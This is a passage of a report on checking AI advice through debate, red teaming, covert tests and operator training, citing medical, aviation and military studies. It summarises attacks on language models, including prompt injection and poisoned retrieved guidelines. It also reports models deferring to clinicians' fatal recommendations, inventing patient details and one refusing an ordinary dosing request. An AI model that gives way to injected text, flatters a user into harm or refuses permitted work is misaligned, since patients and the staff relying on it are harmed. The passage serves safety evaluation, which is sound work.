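A critique can also anchor everyone who reads it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a conference submission using the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but an organisation shouldn't count on two reviewers' judgements being independent if both have read the same critique.

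### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who were not experts in the subjects debated, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and then chose again.

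Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. When a single AI argued for one answer and participants could question it, accuracy barely changed (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate result is encouraging, but the judges began below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because about half of them started with a false belief about the subject. If they had all guessed at random after the debate, accuracy would still have risen by about 9 points. The published percentages imply about 90 judges, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points and may be no better than guessing.

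When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers into a vote that gave more weight to more confident people, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer added nothing. An organisation that tries debate should therefore collect several separate judgements rather than hold a meeting.

It is less clear whether AI can replace the human judges. When Carro and colleagues tested models without planting a belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most of the other models did not improve significantly, and one small model became much worse. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by contrast, AI judges with human-like personas did better than the human judges, who were right about 70% of the time.

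In Carro and colleagues' experiment, one debater always defended the true answer, which a hospital could not guarantee. If neither AI debater has considered the patient's disease, both will defend a wrong diagnosis, and the judge can only choose the more convincing one. Carro and colleagues also note that, in earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could draw on a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, judges did not consistently do better than they would have by answering the question directly.

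### Deciding what to display

The right display depends on how hard the AI's advice is to check, which a small trial can establish. The organisation gives its reviewers all the evidence from past cases whose correct answers it already knows, but not the AI's advice. The reviewers work first within the normal time limit, then with as much time as they want.

If reviewers usually get the answer right within the time limit, the evidence is quick to check. The software should show the exact passage, measurement or image beside the recommendation and make the full file easy to open. A court clerk who can see the date of a debt does not need a paragraph explaining why the claim is still valid. The software should leave out confidence scores and explanations unless a test with both right and wrong advice shows that they raise the catch rate by more than they raise the rate of false overrides.

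If reviewers get the answer right only with extra time, the evidence is slow to check. In that case, the AI should gather the evidence, and the software should hide the AI's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, as in independent-first review. It may also help to split the case into questions that can be answered separately, such as whether the creditor has calculated the interest correctly. Reviewers can give the extra time to cases with low AI confidence or an objection from a second model, as long as they also give it to a random sample of the other cases.

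If reviewers still get the answer wrong with unlimited time, the question is beyond their competence, and an explanation will mostly give them more claims to take on trust. The case should go to somebody who can judge it. If nobody can, several people could each read a debate and vote, but even in the best result above, about a third of the groups' answers were wrong. That may be good enough for a decision that is easy to reverse, but not for one such as boarding a ship.

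## Red teaming the AI's advice before it is used

Reviewers will always miss some wrong advice, so an organisation should look for the AI's weaknesses before anyone relies on it. A red team gives the system cases on which it is likely to fail and checks the answers. The tests should cover the whole system staff will use, including the documents the AI retrieves and the instructions the organisation has added, because any of these can cause a wrong answer. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Microsoft's red team attacks complete products as a real attacker would, instead of testing only the models inside them.

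### From the first case to the retest

The organisation first lists the decisions that the advice will affect and the harm that each kind of wrong answer could do. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate whether harmful recommendations could cause a patient mild, moderate or severe harm, or death. With ratings like these, the red team can spend most of its time on the worst outcomes rather than on trivial failures.

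A red team needs people who know the subject and people who know how to attack AI systems. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with 80 participants and at least one clinician and one computer scientist at every table. The clinicians contributed medically and ethically difficult scenarios, and the technical participants knew how to test a model's limits. The team also needs enough time. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task mostly tried easy attacks, which may leave more complex risks untested.

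Before running a case, the team writes down the right answer and the answers that would be dangerous, so that a fluent reply can't change anyone's mind about what is right. It also runs a version of each case without the trap. If the AI gets both versions wrong, the trap did not cause the failure.

Experts then score the answers without knowing which version of the system produced them. Chang and colleagues had two medically trained reviewers judge each answer, with a third to settle disagreements. An AI judge is cheaper, but *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reports that clinicians consistently found failures that automated scoring missed, particularly in well-written answers that left out a necessary safety step.

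Next, the team groups the failures by cause. Twenty wrong doses may all come from one outdated table, and replacing it fixes them all. If the organisation can't fix a cause, it can block the affected questions, such as those about children's doses, or send them to a pharmacist. It can also use the failures as teaching cases for operators.

After a repair, the team should write new cases of the same type, because the developer may have fixed only the examples it was shown. The team should also run ordinary cases, because a repair can make an AI too cautious to be useful. In the workshop, GPT-4 refused to suggest a dose of an antidepressant for a 92-year-old woman with depression.

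The organisation should repeat the tests whenever the model, its instructions or its data change. Chang and colleagues ran 376 prompts through four versions of ChatGPT and judged 20.1% of the 1,504 answers inappropriate. GPT-3.5 did worst, at 25.8%, and the newer versions ranged from 16.5% to 20.4%. Of the 279 prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately, 81 drew an inappropriate answer from at least one newer version. An upgrade can therefore make some answers worse even when the average improves. Some of the 81 may be due to chance, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently. The team should therefore run every test several times.

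Confirming that an upgrade has made rare failures rarer can take thousands of tests. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a team needs about 3,700 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### What to put in the cases

Some test cases should contain a false detail. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 300 simulated patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, sign or disease. On average, the models elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of their answers. Instructions designed to prevent this lowered the average to 44%. GPT-4o did best, but even with those instructions it elaborated on 23% of the invented details.

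*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes this experiment as unlike real practice because it relied on intentional misrepresentation. But false details also get into records by accident. Chang and colleagues cite a study that blamed copying and pasting for 2.6% of diagnostic errors at two large medical centres. A red team can make its cases more realistic by using errors from the organisation's own files, such as a test result pasted into the wrong patient's record.

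Other cases should leave out a fact the decision depends on, such as kidney function for a drug dose. A good response would be to ask for it or point out that it is missing. In the workshop, a participant gave GPT-4 a few facts about a woman who had just immigrated from China, then asked it to fill in the blanks in her medical note. GPT-4 added a two-week history of breathlessness, a job as a computer programmer and a cousin who shared her apartment. Chang and colleagues report that the models often invented details like these without marking them as invented.

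Specialists can contribute rare or atypical cases that once misled them. One workshop prompt asked whether a woman with chest pain could be having a STEMI, a heart attack that raises one segment of the heart tracing. Her tracing did not show this rise, and the AI answered no. A reviewer pointed out that the rise can take hours to appear.

To test whether leading questions change the AI's advice, the red team asks the same question neutrally and then with a senior user's wrong opinion attached. Lopez and colleagues gave 61 published cases to eight models in 21 configurations, first without a clinician's reasoning and then with reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. Adding this reasoning reduced how often the models included the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

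The models also repeated, on average, 32% of the clinician's potentially fatal recommendations. Keeping only the recommendations that a model made in more than half of 20 runs cut this to 5%, but this filter may also remove good advice that the model gives less consistently. Telling the AI to ignore its users would be a poor remedy, because the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 points more often when the clinician's reasoning included it, partly because they repeated it.

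A question can also lead the AI without stating an opinion. When workshop participants asked whether doctors should adjust estimates of kidney function for Black patients, the models usually warned that this is outdated, but they usually gave no warning when participants asked for a calculation with the biased equation.

If the AI retrieves documents, the red team should include some containing text that an attacker could have planted. For example, in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, researchers gave language models two guideline excerpts for each of 500 patient cases, one genuine and one they had tampered with, and asked which was more trustworthy. The task may be harder in daily use, because the system may retrieve only the tampered document and have nothing to compare it with. Attackers can also insert text into a conversation. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt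 Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports that this produced unsafe advice in 102 of 108 simulated dialogues.

Finally, the team should test the AI with different patients or sites. When workshop participants changed only the race of a patient who had fallen, the models included pain treatment in the plan for White patients but not for Black patients. Before a system moves to a new hospital, the team should test it on recent cases from that hospital, which may have older patients or different scanners.

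Developers have since replaced many of the models in these experiments, so the failure rates may be out of date. The same types of test cases are still worth running on newer systems.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the AI passes every test. If it really fails in a share p of cases, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. It is close to a simple fraction, which statisticians call the rule of three:

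upper bound ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 wrong recommendations in 10,000. After 3,000, it could still be as high as 0.1%, or 10 in 10,000. The table shows how easily a faulty system can pass.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 300 tests | Chance of passing 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 5% |
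| 0.01% | 97% | 74% |

Three hundred tests without a failure are good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but very weak evidence against one of 0.1%. Kaur examined eight public sets of safety tests, the largest with 2,100 prompts, and concluded that they are big enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Informal tests are much smaller. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder reports asking the chatbot 37 questions and getting some wrong answers. Even if all 37 answers had been right, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 8%.

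A single failure in 300 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Even if the developer repairs the fault, the team has to start again with new cases, because the developer has now seen the old ones.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a team writes 30 cases and makes ten versions of each by changing names and wording. If the AI always passes or fails all ten versions of a case together, the team has effectively run 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 10%. If results for versions of the same case are only weakly correlated, at 0.1, the 300 tests are equivalent to roughly 158 independent tests, and the bound is about 1.9%. Kaur likewise counts a hundred questions from one expert as a single trial when each question depends on the last answer.

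A clean result also means little if the team would have missed the fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials that report no side effects, saying that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked as well as how many patients they studied. A red team can measure its thoroughness by attacking a system with a known fault. Suppose its attacks succeed against 90% of systems with a serious fault and 10% of acceptable ones. If they fail against a new system, the odds that it has a serious fault fall to a ninth of what they were. If the attacks instead succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, their failure cuts those odds by only a third.

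### Why the failure rate in the tests is not the failure rate in use

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the AI's failure rate in daily use only if the tests are a random sample of the cases the AI will handle. Red-team cases are not a random sample, because the team chose them to make the AI fail.

For *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) took medical exam questions that a model had answered correctly and let an automated attacker change them, for example by adding a distracting story or a physiologically impossible value. The attacker saw the model's earlier answers and had up to five rounds to make the model fail. The attacker succeeded on 94% of the questions for the median model and 69% for the most resistant one.

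The attacker needed to succeed only once in five rounds, so these figures don't mean that the models give wrong answers to 94% of medical questions. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, the attacker would succeed on 92% of questions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) warns that comparing the success rates of two red teams can also mislead, because the teams may count success differently or allow different numbers of attempts. An organisation that compares two products should use the same cases, number of attempts and scoring for both.

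Red-team results can also make a system look safer than it is. A team that tested the AI stethoscope only on dogs would never discover that it fails in cats.

An organisation therefore needs a set of difficult cases to find faults and a random sample of real cases to estimate how often the AI fails. It can also combine a red-team result with a count from its own records to estimate how often a particular fault will cause errors. Suppose a hospital finds that 0.5% of its cases contain a false detail. If the AI builds on such details 66% of the time, as Omar and colleagues' models did, the hospital can expect 33 wrong answers from this cause in 10,000 cases. The improved instructions would reduce that to 22. This assumes that the details invented for the test mislead the AI about as often as false details in real cases. The method does not work for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who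 finds a weakness can use it as often as they like.

### Whether red teaming changes anything

Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming can become "security theater", which reassures regulators and the public without making anyone much safer. They examined six exercises on AI models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All six revealed problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Examples of the problems were published for only three of the exercises. Developers proposed or made repairs, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the repairs had worked.

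A developer that repairs a fault may have good reason to go ahead with a release, so the six releases alone do not show that the exercises were useless. Feffer and colleagues accept that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they object to treating red teaming as the answer to every risk when nobody has specified what it must cover or what should happen as a result.

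OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* describes a US Defense Department exercise in which more than 200 participants tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, and reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. That total does not show how often the models failed or how serious the failures were. CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that the department expected to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools. The exercise will have had an effect if the department rejects a product because of those tests.

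Organisations can make such effects more likely by publishing the scope of the exercise, including the system version and the serious risks that the team knowingly left untested. A hospital that buys the system can then see whether anyone has tested the uses it plans. Publishing the exact attacks could help attackers, but a list of untested risks reveals much less.

They should also decide in advance which results would stop or restrict the system. Kaur recommends that before testing begins, as in drug trials, they register the types of harm, the failure rates the tests should be able to detect and the decision criteria. For example, a hospital might decide that the AI may not recommend doses for children if it gives even one potentially fatal answer in 3,000 representative cases. Without a rule like this, managers who have already announced a launch date will be tempted to dismiss that answer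 as an exception.

Someone must have the power to apply the rule. Feffer and colleagues point out that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team often lacks the power to block one. A large customer can solve part of this problem by refusing to buy. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the US Defense Department set standard safety thresholds for the AI it buys and allow red teaming before deployment.

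Red teaming can also be worthwhile when it leads to restrictions on the AI's use instead of stopping its release. If the AI accepts invented laboratory tests, a hospital can allow it to interpret only results that come directly from the laboratory's database. If it changes its advice to agree with senior doctors, the software can run it before they enter an opinion. Both restrictions would be easy to check later, unlike a general promise to use the system carefully.

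*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises current red teaming for concentrating on technical flaws in models. Testing the AI's advice, however thoroughly, will not show whether staff would act on a wrong answer. That requires separate tests of the staff and their institution.

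## Red teaming the decision process

Suppose a hospital's AI recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. The doctor may spot the error, the pharmacist may query the dose, or each may assume the other has checked. To find out which happens, the hospital has to give its staff a wrong recommendation and see whether anyone stops it. It can do this secretly during normal work or openly in an exercise. It can also appoint people to argue against recommendations before anyone acts on them.

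### Covert tests at airports

Airport security has a long public record of covert testing, and screening officers' work resembles reviewing AI advice. Software in body scanners marks possible threats on a generic outline of the passenger, and an officer then has to find out what is there. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, sends undercover testers through them, as does the inspector general of its parent department, Homeland Security.

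*Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the TSA's inspection office runs its tests. Specialists build the fake bombs and hide them the same way every time. The testers pose as passengers, with a story to explain their trip. The airport's security director hears about the test only just before it begins. The team tests several checkpoints at once and then leaves, because news of a test spreads quickly. Afterwards, the testers discuss the result with the officers, and an officer who fails can't do that task again without retraining.

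In 2015, the inspector general's testers got fake weapons or explosives past the officers in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures*. That number comes from anonymous officials, because the government keeps the detailed results secret. One tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

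Roth (2015), the inspector general at the time, told Congress that the testers were ordinary auditors without special training. The results were consistent across all eight airports, and the failures involved technology, procedures and people. Roth (2016) explains in *Frustrated Travelers* that the tests covered the scanner software and the officers together. A test of the scanner alone could not have exposed the poor pat-down.

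The secretary of homeland security ordered the TSA to revise its screening procedures immediately, according to Federal News Network's *Homeland Security to revise airport security after report* (2015). The TSA also looked for causes, and Neffenger, its head at the time, blamed managers' emphasis on speed, which pressured officers to clear passengers without resolving alarms properly (*TSA's 2017 Budget*, 2016). Officers also didn't fully understand what their equipment could and couldn't detect. The TSA retrained more than 42,000 officers and managers in about ten weeks, and Neffenger told senators he was confident that it had corrected the immediate problems.

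The next published tests gave little support to that confidence. In 2017, screening failed more than half the time, and *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source who said a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". The summary by the inspector general's office (DHS OIG, 2017) gives no rate but confirms weaknesses in officers' performance, equipment and procedures. Although 80% is lower than the 2015 failure rate of 96%, the testers may have used different items and airports, so outsiders can't tell whether the retraining helped. An organisation that wants to measure improvement has to repeat some scenarios exactly. According to GAO, the TSA later began to do this with Index Testing, which tracks how often officers detect certain items over time.

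### When staff recognise the test

Airports also ran covert tests, but these overstated how well officers performed. When a contractor repeated the airports' tests in 2015, officers did worse. GAO's auditors learned some of the reasons when they observed testing. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, an officer said colleagues often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag. Officers passed every airport-run test that the auditors watched, but they failed many of those run by a team from headquarters.

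Sometimes someone warns the staff who are being tested. Defense Daily describes a message on a TSA network warning staff that undercover testers had altered their boarding passes and were travelling as a couple, and that the woman's photo ID did not match her appearance. A senior official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that it had compromised the tests.

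Staff may learn to recognise planted AI advice, for example because it always concerns patients with no previous visits or is worded unlike the AI's real advice. The organisation can check for this by having an outside team run some of the same tests. If staff catch 90% of the errors planted by the internal team but only 50% of those planted by the outside team, they have probably learned to recognise the internal team's tests. Testers should also ask staff afterwards whether they suspected a test, and report the cases where they did separately.

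### Testing a hospital or a command staff

Hospitals can run covert tests without harming anyone. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment in which an unknown man who said he was a doctor phoned 22 nurses and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug, twice the maximum daily dose on its label. The pills were harmless, and an observer stopped the nurses before they could give them, but 21 of the 22 had been about to do so. In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a similar test with a drug that the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses were prepared to give the overdose. The two studies differ in other ways, but they suggest that a test should let staff look things up and ask someone, as they normally could.

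To test an AI that recommends doses, a hospital could add a fictitious patient to its records and attach a recommendation for ten times the right dose. The order would go through the usual checks, but the software would block it from the dispensing machine. A pharmacist who knew about the test would stand by as a second barrier. A controller would end the test after a fixed time, or immediately if a real patient needed the staff. On a ward, where nurses would notice an empty bed, an actor could play the patient.

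Staff should know that covert tests will happen during the year, but not when. Managers should also promise not to punish individuals who fail, because otherwise staff have a strong reason to warn each other. A few tests can reveal a missing check, but a reliable catch rate would require regularly planting errors in daily work.

A military staff should run such tests on a closed exercise network. If testers put a false report into a live intelligence system, somebody could copy it into a real briefing and cause an incident like the one with the Chinese ship.

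As in tests of the AI itself, the testers should choose which errors to plant by the harm they could do. GAO found that one TSA office relied mainly on its own judgement to choose what to test. TSA's risk assessment for 2016 listed 20 possible attacks through the faster lanes for trusted passengers, but only one of the office's 30 test scenarios for 2017 used those lanes. A hospital could make the same mistake by planting many wrong billing codes and no wrong doses.

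### Organised dissent

Covert tests measure how often people fail to object to wrong advice, and organised dissent is meant to make them object more often. Armed forces use red teams to provide this dissent as well as to play the enemy. The US Army has trained officers at Fort Leavenworth since the 2000s to question a commander's plan, for example by listing its assumptions and asking what would happen if each were false. One assumption behind an AI recommendation might be that the ship in the AI's summary is the ship the navy is following.

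The simplest method is to appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to attack the proposal. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the "expert" approach, in which people received a recommendation without any criticism of it. He found no clear advantage for dialectical inquiry, in which people also receive a counterplan based on opposite assumptions. The expert approach is a reasonable stand-in for AI advice, but participants in the laboratory did not risk their careers by siding with the critic.

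The critic's sincerity also seems to matter. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who sincerely disagreed with their group with people told to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent stimulated more original thinking and more solutions, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned position. Role-played dissent also seemed to make people think of further reasons for their original view.

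Schwenk's and Nemeth's results don't conflict, because an assigned critic can be better than none and still be worse than someone who really disagrees. Nemeth's team measured the quality and quantity of ideas, not how often groups noticed a wrong recommendation. Still, a commander would do well to ask first whether anyone already doubts the advice. If nobody does, the devil's advocate should have time to look for new evidence, for example by calling the port that loaded the ship. That evidence is useful whether or not the advocate believes the AI.

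### Competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies also teach a more formal method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence, and mark in a grid whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. They try to reject explanations, and favour the one with the least evidence against it. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

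In a 2019 study, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a task with correct probabilities that could be calculated. The analysts who had learned the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. One experiment this small can't settle whether the method ever works, but it gives agencies little reason to rely on it.

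In a related 2018 paper, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami reported that analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. The researchers cut the error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts. A staff could therefore collect separate probability estimates before its meeting instead of filling in a grid together.

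AI advice creates another problem for the grid. Suppose a ship is carrying machine parts, but a chatbot has labeled them as weapon parts.

| Evidence | If weapon parts | If machine parts |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identified weapon parts | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| An intelligence report identified weapon parts | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| The loading port recorded machine parts | Doesn't fit | Fits |

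Two items weigh against machine parts and one against weapon parts, so an analyst who counts them will choose the wrong explanation. If an officer wrote the intelligence report from the chatbot's answer, the first two rows are a single piece of evidence. Analysts should trace each row to its origin before they fill in the grid.

### What recent military experiments have found

Recent military experiments with AI advisers have mostly examined the quality of the advice or people's willingness to follow it. In September 2025, the US Air Force compared several AI tools with military professionals in a complex battle scenario. The best tool produced plans faster and with fewer errors, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). That result is a good reason to use the tool, but it doesn't show whether a staff would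 notice a bad plan.

*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made combat decisions with a replica of a real AI targeting aid. They tended to resist its advice, especially when an attack could cause high collateral damage, but explanations made them less resistant. This is evidence against the common fear that soldiers will simply obey the AI, though the same resistance can also lead them to override correct recommendations.

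Neither experiment shows who on a staff would challenge a wrong recommendation, or whether they would do so in time. There is little public evidence on either point, so armed forces need exercises that test both.

### A worked exercise

Suppose a naval staff in a red-team exercise has to decide whether to board a merchant ship. The organisers have planted one flaw in the AI assistant's summary of the intelligence, which attributes one ship's suspicious cargo to another ship with almost the same name. Anyone who opens the source documents can see that the two ships have different registration numbers.

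The exercise director, the observers and the technician who planted the flaw know about it. So does a safety officer, who keeps the orders off real communication channels. The commander knows only that the exercise will test how the staff uses AI. Other teams receive the same scenario with a correct summary, so the organisers can also count how often a staff cancels a justified boarding.

At each desk, an observer records whether the person opened the sources, voiced a doubt and told somebody who could act on it. The observer also notes how much time was left before the boarding. The table gives invented results for 20 teams that were given the wrong summary.

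| Point in the process | Teams in which the error got this far | Somebody voiced a doubt | Somebody stopped the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 20 | 7 | 5 |
| Intelligence supervisor | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Operations planner | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Legal adviser | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Commander | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Five of the 20 teams boarded the wrong ship. Three of the operations planners had doubts, but none stopped the plan. Perhaps they thought the question was for the intelligence staff, or perhaps they had no authority to delay the operation. Training them to be more suspicious would not solve either problem, but giving them the right to pause the plan might. That right would have prevented at most three of the five boardings, and possibly none, because the three planners may have been on teams where someone else later stopped the plan.

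In the debrief, before the director reveals the flaw, each participant should write down what they believed at each stage and why. Once they know about the flaw, they may remember having had more doubts than they did. The group can then compare these notes with the observers' records.

The debrief should describe the cause specifically. "The planner saw the wrong registration number but had nobody to call" is much easier to act on than a vague label. The TSA's testers had to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or not taking the task seriously enough. The headquarters testers GAO interviewed said they chose one particular label by default once they had ruled out the other two.

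With five wrong boardings among 20 teams, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, and most commands will run far fewer exercises. A small exercise is therefore better for finding weak points than for certifying that a staff is safe.

### Access and authority

A red team also needs the freedom to produce an unwelcome result. In Millennium Challenge, a large US wargame in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet early on with a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what Van Riper could do next. They had a reasonable motive, since thousands of people were waiting to test other parts of the plan, but the findings of a restarted exercise must still include the first result.

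The testers should report to someone above the managers whose process they test. The inspector general of Homeland Security has strong protection on paper, including a legal right to the department's records. The secretary can limit that access or end an audit on national security grounds, but must give the reasons in writing, and Congress must then be told.

In practice, the department found other ways to limit access, according to a letter from the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, that Senator Peters (2026) passed on. For example, the TSA supplied extracts from a passenger-screening database but refused direct access, so the auditors couldn't check their accuracy. The department's top lawyer wanted more justification for the auditors' requests. A hospital red team would face the same difficulty if the department it was testing chose which AI recommendations to hand over.

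Findings also have to reach the people who can act on them. In July 2025, the department began to let passengers keep their shoes on. Covert tests then found that scanners could not screen shoes effectively. The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, a group that excluded the TSA's leaders, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. In March 2026, Cuffari was still waiting for a formal response to the November 2025 report. A senator pointed out in a letter that the legal deadline was 90 days, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*.

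The department and the TSA dispute this account. They say they have taken all the recommended steps and cite more than 1,000 red-team tests as evidence that the policy is safe, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. The number of tests does not show that the policy is safe unless the public also knows how many tests involved shoes and how many of those the officers passed.

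Findings can go unresolved even when nobody hides them. In 2015, the TSA set up a process to fix weaknesses that affected the whole agency. By September 2018, its inspection office had submitted nine weaknesses, and the TSA had formally resolved none of them through the process. In some cases, the agency took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible. GAO blamed the delays partly on a lack of deadlines.

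Agreeing on the consequences in advance can prevent much of this, as with tests of the AI itself. A hospital might decide that if a tenfold overdose gets past both the doctor and the pharmacist, the head of pharmacy has 30 days to fix the process. In the meantime, a second pharmacist must independently calculate every AI-recommended dose. This extra check should end only after the staff stop the error when the red team repeats the test with a different drug.

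## Training operators to recognise wrong advice

The errors that get past staff in a red-team exercise can also serve as training material. Organisations prepare operators for wrong advice in four main ways. Pharmacists who review an AI's drug doses, for example, could take a course on how such systems work and why they make mistakes (general AI literacy), or read a notice that some of the doses are wrong (a warning). They could also practise with the AI while it gives wrong doses (failure exposure), or learn which doses it tends to get wrong, such as those for children (failure-pattern teaching).

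Several experiments, including some of Dietrich Manzey's, have reduced automation bias. In 2010, Manzey and Raja Parasuraman concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training or instructions cannot prevent it, in beginners or in experts, which still seems true if "prevent" means "eliminate".

### General AI literacy

In 2025, before their traffic-light trial, Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong advice would mislead physicians trained in AI literacy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT-4o recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with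 deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians did not have to open the recommendations, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14.0 percentage points across all six cases, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three.

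Some of that loss occurred because the physicians lacked good advice on some cases, while the comparison group had it on every case. In a companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with AI training scored 71.4% with access to a language model and 42.6% without it. If the cases in the two trials were about equally hard, physicians who received three flawed recommendations out of six still did far better than they would have without AI.

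Every physician in the 2025 trial had taken the course, so the result shows that 20 hours of training were not enough, but not how much they helped. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25, in which case the course reduced the loss by 11. To find out, researchers would have to give both kinds of recommendation to trained and untrained physicians. The companion trial doesn't answer this question because all its physicians had training too.

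The diagnosis researchers Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source has such an effect. A misleading referral letter from a colleague might have done the same damage. The trial can't rule this out, because no one was given the same errors as advice from a person. The Monash experiment with teachers, described earlier, suggests that an AI label matters, while the earlier chest X-ray study found that the label had no significant effect on accuracy. If the reply is right, a course about AI addresses only part of the problem, and physicians would benefit more from practice in checking any suggestion, from a person or an AI, against the patient's findings.

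People may also be poor judges of whether the AI has helped them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then a case to diagnose before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported being influenced by it more than students whose accuracy stayed the same reported. They noticed that they had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was an improvement. A teacher who asks students to reflect on the AI's influence should therefore also show them the right answer.

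Training in the subject may protect people from wrong advice more than training in AI does. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians without formal AI education to judge whether children's records indicated autism. When the software's suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had completed their medical training were right 67% of the time and trainees 0%. The published percentages imply that these figures represent four of six decisions and none of four, so the evidence is weak. When the software was right, the fully trained clinicians were right slightly less often than the trainees (56% and 69%), so they may just have been more willing to disagree with it.

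### Warnings

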